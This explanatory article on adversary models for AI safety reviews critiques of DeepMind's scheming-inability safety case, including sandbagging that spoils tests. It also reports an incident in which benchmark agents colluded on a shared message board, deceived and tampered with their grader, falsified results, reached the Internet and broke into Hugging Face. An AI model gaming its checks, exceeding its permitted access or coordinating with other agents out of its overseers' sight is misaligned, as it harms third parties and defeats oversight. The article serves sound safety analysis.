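Access is the easiest part to write down. A developer decides which files an AI can open, which tools it can run and which networks it can use, and can check every entry on the list. But the list covers only the access the developer knows about, and one permitted service may give the AI access to others.

A company can easily count the copies of a model it runs, but it is harder to predict whether they would cooperate. A criminal who wants 1,000 accomplices has to recruit them, pay them and keep them quiet, but if a company runs 1,000 copies of a misaligned model, each copy already has potential accomplices. Because the copies share their training, the company can't assume that only a few of them would break the rules.

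### Google DeepMind's argument from inability

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case that avoids specifying the AI's goal. According to its main claim, the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report the argument and their objections in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The argument has two steps:

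1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and *stealth*, the ability to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind based the first step on published research and on its analysis of how an AI used inside the company could sabotage code, research or decisions. For the second step, it tested the model on tasks that stood in for each ability. It expected the conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months.

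The argument fails only if the model has both abilities, stealth and awareness. How much safety this adds depends on whether both sets of tests could fail for the same reason. Suppose each set has a 10% chance of having missed a real ability. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the model has both abilities is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But a model that sandbagged, deliberately doing badly whenever it recognized a test, would spoil both sets at once, and the chance could be close to 10%. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind offered no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging.

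They also dispute the first step. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 an error in new software at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary checks let through one bad change to a powerful system, and no saboteur was involved.

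CrowdStrike is a stronger example than Knight Capital, whose loss falls short of the reviewers' threshold for severe financial harm, a loss of more than $1 billion. The reviewers set their own threshold because DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm. Both cases were accidents, but a misaligned AI with permission to make such changes could presumably do the same thing deliberately. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting this, which they considered an intuitive analogy rather than evidence. An AI also works faster than an employee and may produce more than anyone can check.

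The reviewers rated the tests somewhat more highly. They thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

Part of the difficulty is that DeepMind didn't say what "the model" includes. It might mean only the language model, or also the software around it, which can provide tools, long-term memory and notes from earlier work. This undermines the claim about knowledge. A model may be unable to work out where it is running or who reviews its output, but it doesn't need to if the software provides the project notes and a description of the review procedure. Companies have a good reason to supply those documents, because they make an assistant more useful. DeepMind could answer this objection by testing the complete system, but it would have to repeat the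 tests whenever the software changed.

The description of access was also incomplete. DeepMind said the case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Search, Android and Chrome.

The review was itself limited, since six people worked on it for about a day a week over three months and had little contact with DeepMind. They judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had published it only as research. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument and releasing its tests, which made the review possible. Their objections show that the evidence supports a narrower claim, about Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance on certain tasks in 2025, but they don't show that the model could have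 caused severe harm.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

Less than three months after the review appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to capture a secret string, called a flag. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and OpenAI's own technical report allow a comparison with what the test's design assumed:

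| | What the design assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Capture the flag by using the specified flaw | Get a passing score, if necessary by deceiving the grader |
| Knowledge | Each agent knows its own task | Agents shared discoveries, files and stolen credentials |
| Capabilities | Each agent has only its own skill | Groups did things that no single agent probably could have |
| Access | Approved software packages, with no direct route to the Internet | The open Internet and parts of Hugging Face's internal systems |
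| Number | Tens of thousands of agents working separately | About 1,200 on a shared message board, about 700 of them in the attack |

The message board was in a service that supplied software packages to all the agents. Agents could see traces of each other's activity there and began leaving notes. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

### What did the agents want?

In July the agents' motive seemed simple. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report also describes them as looking for solutions online.

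METR later concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated grader worked so that they could fool it. It had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted information about the grader, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to separate and that nobody had time to check the classifications in detail. The motive matters to a defender because an attacker who wants answers will target the places that store them, while one who wants to fool the grader may also target the grading system and the logs, both of which the July agents tried to tamper with.

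The agents' goal also depended on the task. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and some are probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents allowed to reason at greater length were more likely to take part in the discussion. A developer looking for one fixed goal might have missed the task's influence, since much the same model behaved differently when it could finish its task.

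Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and mistakenly believed that the grader would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. Security engineers usually assume a well-informed attacker, who in this case would have had little reason to break into Hugging Face.

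### Cooperation without a plot

Carlsmith's schemer hides its aims from its developers, but the July agents mostly didn't hide theirs. They tried to deceive the automated grader, and about 7% of the records that METR examined contained falsified results from small experiments, but the agents wrote openly about the deception in their reasoning. They usually knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. At least one refused to take part for that reason, but more than 90% of those already active on the board when the attack began joined in.

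The models didn't need much stealth because nobody was watching closely. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19. One of Barrett and colleagues' first doubts about DeepMind's case was that a model doesn't need to be good at hiding if the monitoring is poor. The incident supports this doubt but doesn't settle the question, because it involved another company's models with some safeguards switched off, and the damage was far below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm.

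The agents' willingness to help each other would also have surprised a designer who expected each one to look after its own score. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. METR didn't notice any agents taking advantage of the others' work without contributing. Many of these agents were altruistic toward each other while breaking their developer's rules, a combination not covered by the BAR model for systems whose participants may cheat. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks this habit carried over to the message board.

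Knowledge passed between agents in the same way. One agent near the end of its allowance sent a file of its findings to a new agent with the same task and a much larger allowance. The new agent went on to direct hundreds of others. Testing either agent alone would have underestimated what the new agent knew a few minutes after it arrived.

### Warnings before July

OpenAI's assumption that the agents were isolated was already false in May. According to OpenAI, agents in training began leaving each other notes in the package service that month, and by May 26 some had reached the Internet. An internal team saw some of this activity. On June 27 a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After the service failed on July 4, OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it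 had found and restarted the tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't yet understood the importance of the message board, and the agents had a new one on July 8.

METR's investigation covered events only up to July 13 and left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Its researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the researchers say they might not have noticed if it had lied to them. The researchers also say that agents from other companies have set up similar message boards.

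When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. A developer describing the attacker therefore needs to specify the surrounding software and instructions as well as the model.

### An adversary model for the next test

With what OpenAI's staff had seen by the end of June, they could have written something like this:

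- **Goals:** any, including passing the test by whatever means work
- **Knowledge:** published papers about the test, and anything another agent has found
- **Capabilities:** those of the strongest model with the largest allowance, plus anything a group can do together
- **Access:** every service an agent can reach, and whatever those services can reach
- **Number:** every agent in the run, all cooperating

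In theory, OpenAI's test would have failed against this attacker, because all the agents shared one package service that could fetch material from outside. Giving each agent its own copy of the service, with no outside connection, would have removed that particular link.

The access entry would still be the hardest to get right. The agents reached the Internet through flaws that even the maker of the package service didn't know about. The first message board didn't require a flaw, because the agents used permissions that OpenAI had given them to install software.
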